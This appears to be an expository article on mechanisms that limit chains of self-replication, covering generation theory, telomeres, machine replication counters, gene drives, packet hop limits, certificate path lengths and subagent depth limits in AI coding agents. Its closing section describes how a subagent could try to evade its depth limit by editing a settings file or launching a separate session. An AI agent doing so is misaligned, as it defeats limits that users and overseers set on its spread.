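One example is the factory with a planning machine, which may build a foundry at any whole-number level. A machine at level 5 belongs to M5 but not to M6. The planning machine belongs to every set, because it can build a foundry at a level high enough for any number of generations, even though every line of descent from it ends.

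No two neighbouring sets are equal in this factory, so the system has infinite rank. The planning machine has full rank and appears to meet the theory's threshold for being able to build a machine of its own rank, but each of its products has a finite rank. The threshold as Menezes and Kabamba summarise it therefore fails in this case.

The test works again if every machine has only finitely many possible products, as in a factory with a fixed catalogue of machines and parts. By Kőnig's lemma, a machine in such a system that can start lines of every length can also start an endless one, and every machine in that line has full rank. For other systems, a mathematician can extend the ranks with ordinals, giving the planning machine a rank above every whole number.

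### How errors ended the line of a simulated arm

Kabamba and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated two-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm picks up the components of another arm and places them with some error. The researchers counted reproduction as successful if the components lay within an allowed tolerance. The errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed.

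They attribute the growth to the geometry of the arm. An arm with misplaced parts misplaces the next arm's parts too, and a small error at a joint becomes a large one at the hand. If a joint is off by a tenth of a degree, a hand half a metre away misses its target by about 0.9 mm.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can end a line. Suppose the tolerance is 1 mm, and each arm has 1.5 times its builder's error plus a new error of 0.1 mm. If the first arm is perfect, the next four have errors of 0.1, 0.25, 0.475 and about 0.81 mm. The one after that has an error of about 1.32 mm, which exceeds the tolerance, so the line fails.

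When the researchers gave the simulated arm sensors to detect its errors and feedback control to correct them, the failures stopped. Suppose that in the model, feedback removes 80% of each error before the arm fixes the component in place. Each arm then has 0.3 times its builder's error plus a fresh error of 0.02 mm, and the total never reaches 0.03 mm. Even removing 40% would be enough, since the error would settle at 0.6 mm. The correction can be imperfect, but it has to stop each generation from magnifying the last one's error and keep the remaining error within the tolerance.

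Kabamba and colleagues also calculated the arm's rank threshold and its information threshold, the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate. Both thresholds correctly predicted failure without error correction and success with it. The rank threshold's correct predictions provide less support than they seem to, because an arm's rank depends on whether its products can reproduce, which is what the simulation determined.

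In the experiment, the uncorrected arm's line ended, but adding sensors and a control loop was enough to keep the line going. An owner who relies on accumulating errors to stop crude machines from reproducing could therefore lose that safeguard through an ordinary improvement in quality.

Feedback depends on an accurate sensor. If each arm checked its work with a ruler copied from its builder's, errors could build up undetected and the line might fail. Engineers could prevent that by using a standard that isn't copied from machine to machine, such as the wavelength of a laser.

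### Why no general test can tell whether a line ends

The ranks in the workshop were easy to calculate because the table lists everything each machine can build. If machines contain computers that decide what to build, no general procedure can determine whether a line of machines will end.

Suppose a builder carries a program and a record of how far the program has run. It runs one step and then, unless the program has finished, builds a successor with the same program and an updated record. The line of machines ends if and only if the program halts. A general test for whether lines end would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no test can do this for every program.

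Sayama gives a well-known simplified version of the proof. Suppose a machine could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts. An engineer could adapt it to decide whether a program halts when its input is its own description, and then modify it to loop forever if the answer is yes and halt if the answer is no. Given its own description, the modified machine would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the original machine cannot exist.

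Deciding whether lines end is also no harder than deciding whether programs halt, provided that a computer can work out what each machine builds and that each machine builds finitely many products. A program could work through the family one generation at a time and stop when no builders are left. It would halt exactly when every line ended, so a test for whether programs halt could also be used to determine whether the lines end.

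The proof rules out only a test that works for all builders. If the builder that runs a program also has a counter that starts at 1,000 and falls by 1 with each new machine, its line ends within 1,000 generations, whatever the program does. But the counter also stops lines that would have ended by themselves a little later, such as one whose program needs 1,002 steps.

The proof also assumes that machines can grow. Some programs need more and more memory, so successors must sometimes be larger than their builders. If no machine could hold more than a fixed number of bits, a line without outside inputs would eventually either end or repeat an earlier machine exactly and then cycle forever. An inspector could in principle wait to see which happened, but even 300 bits have more than 10⁹⁰ possible settings, so the wait might be impractically long.

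#### Three possible futures

If each machine builds at most one product, and its design and memory completely determine that product, a line must reach a machine that builds nothing, settle into a repeating cycle, or continue for ever without repeating. The builder that runs a program can produce any of these outcomes, because its program may finish, return to an earlier state, or count upwards for ever. The end or the cycle may come after any number of generations, and the cycle may have any length. A line that has run for a thousand generations without ending or repeating may therefore still end or repeat later.

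Inputs from outside make prediction harder still. *Autopoietic Automata* (Wiedermann, 2005) describes automata that produce offspring controlled by modified versions of their own programs. Wiedermann proved that one such automaton can give rise to unlimited evolution if suitable inputs reach its descendants. Predicting whether this will happen therefore requires knowing the inputs as well as the first automaton.

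A similar limit applies to inspecting software. Sayama recounts a proof by Cohen that no program can detect every self-replicating computer virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that contained it and replicated exactly when the detector classified the program as non-replicating, so the detector would be wrong. Sayama notes that the same argument rules out a perfect detector for any other behaviour.

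Whether real machines could behave like these builders is a separate question. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that any physical system capable of universal computation can support self-replication. The two abilities differ because, as Sayama observes, a computer can be separate from the symbols it works on, but a constructor must consist of the same kinds of parts it handles.

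#### What an inspector can learn by watching

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, considers how much a simulation can prove. A cellular automaton, the setting in which von Neumann worked out his design in detail, is a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A finite simulation can confirm that a machine has made a certain number of copies by a certain time, but not that the number will grow without limit, because some machines reproduce for a while and then fail. It generally cannot rule out unlimited growth either, because a population that has stopped growing may start again.

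Confirming that a single line ends is easier, because if it does end, someone who watches for long enough will see it happen. But a designer who watches a thousand test lines end has learnt little about lines that start from a different machine or receive different inputs. To cover those, the designer needs an argument that applies to every generation, such as one showing that the level must fall each time.

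Doubrovinski reaches a similar conclusion about unlimited copying and proposes measuring the amount of self-reproduction by the length of a proof. The proof must show that some machinery can do the original machine's reproductive work for any number of copies. Searching through simulations by computer cannot shorten the proof, because no finite number of successful runs establishes the result for every number of copies. The measure depends on the choice of formal theory, since a stronger theory may allow a much shorter proof.

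Doubrovinski compares two imaginary systems in which every object consists of a tape and a machine, and has two offspring with the same tape. In one system, each offspring's machine is built from the instructions on the tape, while in the other it is copied directly from the parent's machine. If the first machine matches its tape, the two systems produce identical family trees for ever, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart by watching an undisturbed run. Damaging the first machine reveals the difference, because its offspring will be sound if machines are built from the tape and damaged if they are copied.

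The distinction matters to anyone who wants to limit generations with a counter. Suppose a machine stores its count in its hardware, and its tape also contains the original count of 1,000. If each machine lowers only its hardware count and then builds its product from the tape, every product starts again at 1,000, even though every machine has followed its instructions correctly. The machine must lower the count on the tape as well. An inspector could check this by changing one machine's hardware count and seeing what count its product starts with.

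### Products with more than one builder

In Gitik's version of generation theory, the generation function takes a set of machines instead of the single builder assumed so far, because several robots may have to work together to make a new one. A rule about levels then has to specify which of the builders the product must be lower than.

Suppose a machine built by several others only has to be at a lower level than one of them. A foundry at level 3 and an arm at level 1 may then build another level 1 arm together, since the new arm is lower than the foundry. The new arm and the same foundry can then build a third arm. The line of arms can continue forever, even though every new arm obeys the rule.

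If a product must be lower than all its builders, the argument for the safeguard holds again, because each machine in a line is lower than the one before it, whichever builder the line passes through. But this rule also forbids the foundry and the arm from building a level 2 machine tool together, even if the arm only holds a part in place. A factory would have to keep low-level helpers away from most high-level work.

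The looser rule still guarantees an end if all the builders retire after making a batch of products. When the foundry and the arm retire, every machine that replaces them is lower than the foundry. Dershowitz and Manna's multiset theorem then implies that all building must end, provided each batch is finite. The endless line of arms requires either that the foundry stay in service or that people keep supplying new foundries.

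Inspectors also have to decide which machines count as builders. An arm could do nearly all the work on a machine tool, and the foundry could tighten the last bolt. If inspectors compared the tool's level only with the foundry's, the tool would pass. The tool could then build another arm, which could do nearly all the work on another tool, and the line could continue forever.

The LEGO robot shows how a formal model can hide such contributions. Menezes and Kabamba describe the prototype robot's last step as taking a finished robot off the hooks of an assembly station. The model records the prototype as the builder and treats the robot on the hooks as a resource. It also assumes an inexhaustible supply of every resource. Without the station where the robot fits its gripper, no new robot would reach the hooks, because the whole sequence depends on the gripper. But the prototype would still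 have full rank under the model's definitions.

A line that depends on a partner in every generation can end when the partner does. Menezes and Kabamba model an aquarium in which algae produce the oxygen that bacteria use to multiply, and the bacteria produce the carbon dioxide that the algae need. In a sealed tank with no other source of carbon dioxide, the algae could not survive long without the bacteria. The line of arms depends on the foundry in the same way, so its owners could stop the line by switching the foundry off.

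### Robots that build robots

Several physical robots have built other robots, though some of those robots cannot build anything themselves. Love's *This Robot Arm Can Build Its Own Robots and Redesign Them* describes a "mother" robot arm, developed by Fumiya Iida of the University of Cambridge, that assembles small motorized cubes into "children" that can move about, and improves on their designs in later generations. Explaining the purpose in Design World, one of the builders said that evolution in a computer is fast and cheap but may produce creatures that bear little resemblance to anything that could exist, while physical robots are realistic but usually keep one shape for their whole working lives.

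The word "generation" has a different meaning in this experiment. The arm builds every child, so the children of one generation do not build the next. Even after a hundred generations, each line of descent would contain only two machines, the arm and one child. In the terms of generation theory, the arm has rank 1 and the children have rank 0. Because the children cannot build, their designs can keep improving without making any line longer.

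Other robots have built working copies of themselves. Modular robots made of cubes can reproduce when they have a supply of more cubes, and the LEGO robot assembles its copy from prepared units. In both cases, people supply the parts that are hard to make. Menezes and Kabamba list motors, sensors and a complete control system among the LEGO robot's resources. If the robot had to start from plastic pellets and copper wire, it could build nothing, and its rank would be 0.

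A machine's rank therefore depends on its supplies as much as on its design. The owners of the LEGO robot could end its line of descendants by withholding the control systems. Someone might also enable the mother robot's children to build machines by adding grippers and controllers to its box of cubes, without changing the arm.

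## Cell lineages and the counters that limit them

Human cells build complete copies of themselves from simple nutrients, but most can do so only a limited number of times. For about fifty years, biologists followed Alexis Carrel in believing that animal cells would multiply for ever in a dish if fed. In 1961, Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead showed that normal human fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells, divide a finite number of times and then stop permanently (Klaver, Steeneken and colleagues, 2026, *Cellular senescence*). Biologists call the maximum number of divisions the Hayflick limit and the permanent halt senescence.

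Hayflick also froze cells after they had completed some of their divisions. Once thawed, the cells completed only the divisions they had left, according to Roka, Solomou and Kattamis (2023) in *Telomere biology*. The limit therefore depends on how many times a cell line has divided, not on how old it is. Freitas and Merkle make the same distinction for machines, which could carry either a clock with an expiry date or a counter that cuts off the power after a fixed number of copies.

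### Telomeres as a level

The cell's counter is its telomeres, the caps at the ends of its chromosomes. In humans they consist of thousands of repeats of the DNA sequence TTAGGG, which do not code for proteins. The enzymes that copy DNA need a short primer to start from and cannot fill the gap that the last primer leaves at the end of a strand, so the telomeres get shorter at each division. When one becomes too short, the cell treats the exposed chromosome end as broken DNA and stops dividing.

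Telomere length works as a level, so the formula for a single scale gives the limit on the number of divisions. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) gives a starting length of 10,000–15,000 bases (DNA letters), a critical length of 4,000–6,000, and a loss of 50–200 per division. The shortest start and highest critical length leave 4,000 bases to lose, or 20 divisions at 200 bases each. The longest start and lowest critical length leave 11,000, or 220 divisions at 50 bases each. The middle values give 60 divisions.

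Ellery puts the observed limit at about 50 divisions, give or take ten, with 80–90 for cells from newborns and 20–30 for cells from elderly people. These figures all lie between 20 and 220, but that range is so wide that they were unlikely to fall outside it. Roka and colleagues give the same starting length and loss per division, and *The tight bond between Fanconi anemia and aging* (2026) also gives a loss of 50–200.

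A guarantee has to use the smallest loss per doubling, which may be below 50 bases. *High resolution long-read telomere sequencing reveals dynamic mechanisms in aging and cancer* (Schmidt, Tyer and colleagues, 2024) reports an average loss of about 39 bases per doubling, based on sequencing whole telomeres from laboratory-grown lung cells. At that rate, 11,000 bases would last 282 doublings. The lengths are also uncertain. *Digital telomere measurement by long-read sequencing distinguishes healthy aging from disease* (2024) reports that an older measuring method overestimates average length by up to several thousand bases. The overestimate would not affect the number of divisions if it were the same for the starting length and the critical length.

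A human cell has 92 telomeres, two on each of its 46 chromosomes, and their lengths vary greatly. In one sample from Schmidt and colleagues, the median length was 9,182 bases at one chromosome end and 2,262 at another. Experiments on yeast in *Both genome instability and replicative senescence stem from the shortest telomere* (2026) indicate that the shortest telomere determines when division stops. If human cells work the same way, each has 92 counters, and the first to run out ends the lineage. If a fault stopped one telomere from shortening, the others would still limit division.

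Cells can also stop dividing well before their telomeres run out. Ellery reports that mouse telomeres are more than 30,000 bases long. With the human figures for loss and critical length, that would allow at least 120 divisions. *Management of multicellular senescence and oxidative stress* (2013) gives a maximum of about 15 doublings for mouse cells in culture, so something other than short telomeres must stop them. Klaver and colleagues list DNA damage and oxidative stress among the other causes of senescence.

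Even with a limit of 50 doublings, one cell could have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, descendants, roughly thirty times the number of cells in an adult human body. The total cannot be larger, because each division replaces a cell with two that have shorter telomeres. Ellery notes that senescence usually sets in long before a population gets that large.

### How cells reset the counter

Telomerase is an enzyme that uses its own short RNA template to add repeats to a telomere. Ellery says it adds about 400 bases, which makes up for the losses of two to eight divisions. A new cell can then have telomeres at least as long as its parent's, which is a reset in the terms used for machines.

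Animals need this reset to reproduce. If telomeres kept shortening in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, each generation would begin with fewer divisions left than the one before, and the species would eventually die out. Telomerase therefore stays active in these germ cells. Roka and colleagues report that in most human tissues its activity peaks in the first weeks of the embryo and is largely absent from birth onward. Exceptions include constantly renewing tissues such as skin, intestine and bone marrow.

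Researchers can also reset ordinary body cells. Klaver and colleagues describe experiments in which added telomerase allowed cells to bypass senescence, which is strong evidence that short telomeres cause it. Schmidt and colleagues compared fibroblasts from six donors, aged 25 to 94, with stem cells made from those fibroblasts. Whatever the donor's age, the stem cells' telomeres averaged 8,000–10,000 bases. They were about 3,200 bases longer than the fibroblasts' telomeres, enough for about 82 more doublings if each doubling removes 39 bases.

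Most cancers use the same enzyme. Sung (2025), in *Alternative Lengthening of Telomeres*, reports telomerase activity in about 85–90% of human cancers. Another 10–15% use alternative lengthening, in which the cell extends a telomere by copying sequence from another telomere. *Telomere Maintenance and DNA Repair* (2025) gives the same percentages. *A Review of Telomere Attrition in Cancer and Aging* (2025) found that alternative lengthening was the main method in 10 of 47 cancer types (21%), but this figure counts cancer types rather than patients.

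The two methods can also occur together. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length and Their Role in Human Disease* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,123 samples in which 31–40% of cancers showed intermediate or high activity of both methods.

These figures suggest that the counter does restrain tumours. Nearly all cancers have a way of lengthening their telomeres, which would be odd if short telomeres did not stop cells from dividing. Telomere lengths in tumours also suggest this. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length and Their Role in Human Disease* cites a study in which 70% of tumours had shorter telomeres than normal tissue. This fits Ellery's account, in which tumour cells first use up their telomeres through rapid division and only later switch on telomerase.

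The counter can fail because every cell with a nucleus contains the genes for telomerase, even if it never uses them. A cancer most often activates this existing enzyme through a change in a gene called TERT or in the DNA that controls it. The 92 counters offer little protection, because telomerase can lengthen them all. Ellery notes that some cancers switch to alternative lengthening under treatment, so drugs that block telomerase may not be enough either.

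A line can also pass the limit while its counter still works. Short telomeres stop division only if the cell responds to them, and that response depends on the proteins p53 and Rb. The lung cells that Schmidt and colleagues studied carried papillomavirus genes that disable both. The cells reached 106 doublings, and their average telomere length fell from 4,276 bases at doubling 66 to 2,746 at the end. Such cells eventually reach a second barrier, crisis, in which they die in large numbers.

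### A telomere for machines

Ellery proposed a similar counter for self-replicating machines. A machine would store its building instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetic rings that each hold one bit. The Apollo spacecraft used this kind of memory. It resists radiation, and a factory on the Moon could make it from local materials. A tail of blank rings would lead into the array, with one ring for each permitted round of replication. Each round would have four steps:

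1. The parent removes one ring from its own tail.
2. A second counter controls how many offspring the parent makes in this round, normally two.
3. The parent assembles blank memory for the offspring, with tails as short as its own has become.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memory.

Ellery prefers removing a ring to lowering a stored number because the physical change is more robust.

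The first step is necessary because a parent machine, unlike a parent cell, still exists after it has made its offspring. If the offspring alone had shorter tails, every line of descent would end, but the first machine could go on making offspring for ever. Since the parent loses a ring too, each round turns one machine into three, each with a tail one ring shorter. A tail of 13 rings therefore limits the total to about 1.6 million machines.

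For exploring the Galaxy, Ellery considers 24 rounds and gives a total of 424 billion machines, but the paper's formula gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion. Adding the populations after every round gives 424 billion, so this appears to be the same double counting as in Ellery and Eiben's lunar estimate.

The design limits both the number of rounds and the number of offspring per round, but Ellery considers the offspring counter a weak point. If it jams, the parent may keep making offspring without removing another ring. Ellery calls this "exactly analogous to biological cancer" and concludes that allowing several offspring per round makes runaway replication possible. Ellery reached this conclusion by reasoning about the design, not by testing it.

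The analogy with cancer is looser than Ellery suggests. Telomerase raises a cell's level, so its line can continue forever, but a jammed offspring counter doesn't raise any machine's level. Every offspring still has a shorter tail than its parent had at the start of the round, so no line can exceed 13 generations after the first machine, though the number of machines has no limit. A closer parallel to telomerase would be a fault in the third step that gave an offspring too long a tail. The parent could do this because it already makes large numbers of rings for the memory itself.

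In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery described a version that is more like a telomere. The copier never copies the ring it starts on, so each copy is one ring shorter than the original. Copying itself causes the loss, so there is no separate shortening step to go wrong. But this leaves the parent's memory unchanged, so the parent would still have to shorten its own tail. If copying continued after the tail had run out, the next machine would lack the first part of its instructions, which might or might not disable it.

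As a last defence, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine. If the machine began a third offspring in one round, the virus would overwrite the settings of the neural networks that control the machine. The networks would then output their own settings instead of doing useful work. This defence needs a way to detect the third offspring without the offspring counter, because a counter jammed at one would never trigger the virus.

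### Which parts of the analogy apply to machines

Cancer is a less alarming precedent if machines lack the features that make it common in cells. Ellery cites a theory that all cells proliferate by default. On this view, other mechanisms restrain division, and damage to them can let cells divide unchecked. Ellery attributes this default to evolution and says it will not apply to self-replicating machines.

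It could apply, however, depending on the design. Ellery's machine replicates until its tail runs out, so it too replicates by default. A machine that needed a new outside signal for every copy would be idle by default, and most faults would leave it idle. Freitas and Merkle note that machines controlled entirely by broadcast instructions generally need no counter, because their operators can order them to shut down permanently.

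Cancers also develop through selection. A body contains trillions of cells, which pass on their mutations when they divide. A cell that has lost one restraint can produce many descendants, some of which may lose another. Engineers could make the same process much less likely in machines by using error-correcting codes and building fewer machines.

Engineers could also build machines that have no means of making a tail. Evolution lacked this option because the body needs telomerase and nearly every cell inherits the full set of genes, including those for telomerase. If tails required a special part from Earth, a machine on the Moon could not lengthen its own tail, even if its program failed completely. This would not work for interstellar probes, which must make everything they need from local materials.

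### Gene drives that run down

Geneticists have designed a hierarchy to limit the spread of engineered genes. An organism normally passes a particular copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive can reach nearly all of them. Drives based on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, carry genes for a cutting enzyme and for guide RNAs that direct it to a particular site. The enzyme cuts the matching chromosome that lacks the drive, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Because the drive copies itself in every generation, it could spread far beyond the population its designers meant to change.

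In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) propose splitting a gene drive into elements, none of which can drive itself. In a chain of three, nothing drives C, C drives B, and B drives A, which carries the desired trait (the cargo). In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) describe the elements as genetic fuel that the system uses up over the generations.

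The chain spreads more slowly than an ordinary self-copying drive. Suppose one organism with a single copy of each element joins a large wild population in which every organism has two offspring. Suppose also that the drive works perfectly and the elements do no harm. The number of organisms carrying C stays at 1 on average, because each of a carrier's two offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting it. B gains one carrier per generation, and A gains as many carriers as B had in the previous generation. After ten generations, there are on average 1 carrier of C, 11 of B and 56 of A. An ordinary self-copying drive would have 1,024 carriers.

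In this calculation C never declines, so B and A go on spreading. The hierarchy prevents C from multiplying, but it does not by itself make C disappear. The chain ends only if C disappears, either by chance or because its carriers leave fewer offspring. Noble and colleagues expect natural selection to remove C first, then B, and finally A.

Noble and colleagues modelled a release of organisms carrying a three-element chain, equal in number to 2% of the population, with a cargo that reduced its carriers' fitness by 8%. When 95% of cuts led to successful copying, the cargo spread to nearly the whole population. At 60%, it spread only if the release was increased to 15%. Longer chains were more powerful. With six or seven elements, 95% copying and a 10% reduction in fitness, a 1% release raised the cargo's frequency above 99% in fewer than 20 generations.

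They also modelled five populations in a row, with a migration rate of 1% per generation between neighbours. A three-element drive released in the first population spread to nearly all of that population. The cargo reached a frequency of about 80% in the second population and 20% in the third, but remained negligible in the fourth and fifth. A self-copying drive took over all five.

After the driving stops, the cargo may persist through ordinary inheritance. In the single-population model, it could remain indefinitely if resistance to it was more harmful than the cargo. In the five-population model, immigrants without the cargo prevented this in the first population. Noble and colleagues therefore warn that a daisy chain alone cannot stop engineered genes from crossing borders.

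These predictions come from simplified models. *Daisy-chain gene drives* (2022), a later modelling study, cautions that its simulations include little of the target species' life history and do not adequately reflect any real population. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* (2020), a European review of rules for genetically modified insects, called daisy-chain drives theoretical.

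The most serious failure would be the chain becoming a loop. Guide RNAs in different elements normally have similar DNA sequences, and cells sometimes exchange DNA between similar sequences, a process called recombination. If the guides that let C drive B moved into A, then A would drive B and B would drive A. Noble and colleagues call this loop a "daisy necklace" and expect that it could spread worldwide, like an ordinary self-copying drive. One such recombination event in one animal might be enough. Their population models leave out these events, so the predicted limits on spread apply only if the chain has not become a loop.

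To reduce the risk, Noble and colleagues looked for guide RNAs with as little sequence in common as possible. They tested dozens of variants in human cells and found 15 that worked about as well as the standard version. They consider this set sufficient for stable chains of up to five elements, with four guides in each driving element. The tests did not measure whether a chain would stay open over many generations, which they say researchers still need to test in large animal populations.

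## Generation counters in networks, certificates and software agents

A human cell carries both its own counter and the gene for an enzyme that can lengthen it. Computer engineers have mostly kept the counter separate from the means of lengthening it. Internet packets, digital certificates and AI agents that start other agents can all have a whole-number limit on the length of a line, enforced by something other than the packet, certificate or agent itself.

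### Packets that lose one at every router

Messages cross the internet in packets. Each router on the way receives a packet and transmits a copy to the next, so a packet's journey is a line of copies. If two routers each treat the other as the way to the destination, they will pass the packet back and forth. Every packet therefore carries a number called the time to live, which each router reduces. A router that reduces it to zero discards the packet and normally notifies the sender. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.2.1.7 Time-to-Live*, which reprints part of an internet standard, lists two functions for the number, ending such loops and limiting how long data can survive in the network.

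The name comes from the original definition, which measured the number in seconds. But the 1981 standard, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2019), required every router to subtract at least one, even if it handled the packet in less than a second.

Without the requirement to subtract at least one, the number might not have ended a loop. Suppose each router takes a thousandth of a second and subtracts only the whole seconds that have passed. Every router then subtracts zero, and the packet circulates forever. Keeping track of fractions would end the loop, but a packet starting at 255, the most the eight-bit field can hold, would last 255 seconds and be copied about 255,000 times. Faster routers would make even more copies in that time, because elapsed time sets no minimum decrease per copy. The requirement sets that minimum at one, so the 255th router at the latest discards the packet,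 however fast the routers are.

In practice, the time-to-live number came to count hops instead of seconds. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.3.1 Time to Live (TTL)* records that a later standard for routers called it "effectively a hop count limit". In *Large RTT or Why doesn't my ping traffic get discarded?*, a discussion among network operators, one participant estimated how many more seconds a delayed packet could have lasted. Another replied that routers must subtract one per hop, and that subtracting more for a long delay is optional. A packet can therefore wait in a queue for a long time and have only one subtracted from its count. IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, calls the field "Hop Limit".

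Senders have to choose a starting value high enough for the longest legitimate journey. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *4.2.2.9 Time to Live* suggests about twice that length, to allow for growth. When the standard was written, messages crossing the United States often passed through 15 to 20 routers, and 64 was a common starting value. However, spare hops let a packet caught in a loop circulate for longer. A packet that enters a two-router loop with 44 hops left goes round about 22 times before a router discards it.

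A packet is only data, so it cannot raise its own number, but a faulty router can raise it. If one router in a two-router loop fails to subtract, the other still subtracts, so the packet lasts about twice as long as it should. If the faulty router adds one each time, it cancels the other's subtraction and the packet never expires.

### Seven hops and thousands of messages

A router normally sends a packet to only one neighbour, so a starting value of 64 allows a chain of at most 64 copies and about 64 copies in total. Flooding removes the one-neighbour restriction. Gnutella, a file-sharing network released in 2000, had no central index of files, so a computer that wanted a file sent a query to all its neighbours. Each neighbour lowered the query's hop count by one and passed it to all its own neighbours except the one it came from.

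Suppose every computer has four neighbours and the count starts at 7. The first computer sends 4 messages, the recipients send 12, the next group sends 36, and so on, for a total of

4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729) = 4,372.

With ten neighbours each, the total is 5,978,710. These figures assume that no two routes lead to the same computer. In a real network many do, and Gnutella computers were supposed to drop any query they had already seen, so the actual total was lower.

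Lowering the starting count from 7 to 5 would cut the first total to 484. As with machines, limiting the length of a line caps the total only because each computer has a limited number of neighbours.

### Certificates that limit further authorities

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website or organisation. Browsers come with a list of trusted root authorities. A root authority can certify other authorities, which can certify websites or more authorities. This creates a chain of certificates from the root to the website, each signed with the key named in the one before.

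An authority's certificate can contain a path-length limit, in a field that *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) lists as "Basic Constraints". According to Mozilla's *pkix_pl_basicconstraints.h*, a Firefox source file, the limit is the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow in a valid chain. The website's certificate at the end does not count. Pigweed, a collection of software for small devices, includes test chains for an authority with a limit of 1. A chain with one more authority and then a final certificate is valid, but a chain with two more authorities is not.

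An authority with a limit of 0 can still certify any number of websites. One with a limit of 1 can certify a thousand other authorities, each of which can certify a million websites. The limit restricts who may pass on the power to certify, and Microsoft's *Basic constraints* gives this as the limit's purpose.

An authority cannot raise its own limit, because the limit is in a certificate signed by its parent, and changing it would invalidate the signature. The authority could write a high limit into a certificate it issues to someone else, but the software that checks the chain applies every limit along it. Suppose authority A has a limit of 2 and certifies B with a limit of 10. A's limit allows only one more authority after B, so B's effective limit is 1. If B certifies C, C's effective limit is 0, whatever limit its certificate contains.

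The browser or other program that receives the chain does this checking. An authority with a limit of 0 can still sign a certificate for another authority, because it has the key it needs, but browsers reject any chain that depends on that certificate. Rejection is enough here because a certificate is useless unless someone accepts it. If a robot arm built another arm against the rule, however, the new arm would work whether or not anyone approved of it. Designers could enforce the rule in a similar way by making each machine depend on a shared service, such as a power grid that supplies only machines with a valid chain of signatures.

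The counting rule also has an exception for self-issued certificates, in which the issuer and the holder have the same name. An authority may need one when it replaces its key, and counting it would use up part of the limit although no new authority has joined the chain. But with this exception, the remaining count no longer falls by a minimum amount with each certificate, so the limit does not by itself cap the number of certificates in a chain.

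This exception led to an error in BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library. The record of the correction, BoringSSL's *crypto/x509*, includes a test chain in which a self-issued certificate has a limit of 0 but another authority follows it. The software should have rejected this chain, but it ignored the certificate's limit, which still applied even though the certificate itself was exempt from the count. An error like this affects every chain that the faulty software checks, though other programs may still reject the same chains.

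### AI agents that start other agents

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and writes software. Many can start subagents that each work on part of the task and report back. If subagents can start their own subagents, the agents form a family tree like a factory's. Depth is the number of layers below the main agent.

Anthropic changed Claude Code's limits on subagents several times in 2026. In June, it let subagents start their own subagents, with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees" (Anthropic, 2026). At first, the program failed to apply the cap to subagents running in the foreground, so they could start nested chains of any length until Anthropic fixed the error. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a new version in July turned nesting off by default and limited the number of subagents running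 at once to 20. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code allows three layers by default and keeps the limit of 20.

OpenAI's Codex also had separate limits on depth and on the number of open threads, each thread being one agent's work. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of 1 and a default of six open threads. It warns that greater depth can cause "repeated fan-out", and that the thread limit does not remove the cost of deeper nesting. By September, OpenAI listed a setting for the number of threads but none for depth, so it is unclear whether Codex still has a depth limit.

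| Product | Layers of subagents | Subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June 2026 | 5, fixed | No set limit |
| Claude Code, late July 2026 | 1 by default, adjustable | 20 by default, adjustable |
| Claude Code, current documentation | 3 by default, adjustable | 20 by default, adjustable |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 by default, adjustable | 6 by default, adjustable |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | Adjustable |

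Neither of Claude Code's limits caps the total number of subagents a session can start, and Anthropic states that there is no such cap. If the main agent and every subagent in the first two layers each start ten subagents, the session has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 in total, even if no more than 20 run at once. The limit of 20 doesn't apply to sessions in a mode called ultracode. In other sessions, the number running can still rise above 20 because restarting a finished subagent doesn't trigger the check.

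OpenClaw, another agent program, limits each agent to five active children by default. With three layers of subagents, that would allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active subagents. A separate setting, which also applies to each parent individually, limits how many of an agent's children can run at the same time.

#### Who keeps the count

The program that runs the agents keeps track of each agent's depth, outside the language model. In Claude Code, a subagent at the depth limit normally does not receive the tool for starting others, so it has to do the work itself. When 20 subagents are running, a request to start another fails with an error. That request can succeed once some have finished, but a subagent at the depth limit stays at the limit however long it waits.

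The program also has to record depth correctly when work resumes. If the main agent starts subagent A, and A starts B, then B is at depth two. If the main agent later resumed B directly, a program that counted depth from the main agent would place B at depth one and allow an extra layer of descendants. Repeating this could extend the line without limit. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, B's depth is fixed when A first starts it, and resuming B does not change it. This is the same remedy as recording a machine's score when it is new instead of measuring it again whenever it builds.

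For the guarantee, an agent's level is the number of layers still allowed below it, which is the limit minus its depth. Raising the limit therefore raises every agent's level at once. When someone raises the configured limit in OpenClaw, existing agents gain the ability to start others. Claude Code's limit was fixed in the program until July, but users can now change it in a settings file.

That flexibility might let a subagent get around the limit. A subagent with permission to edit the settings file could try to raise the limit for later sessions. One with permission to run commands could try to launch a separate session, whose main agent would start at depth zero. Whether either attempt would work depends on what else the user has blocked. The limit is secure only if the subagent cannot change the program that keeps the count or start another copy of it.

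### From software to physical machines

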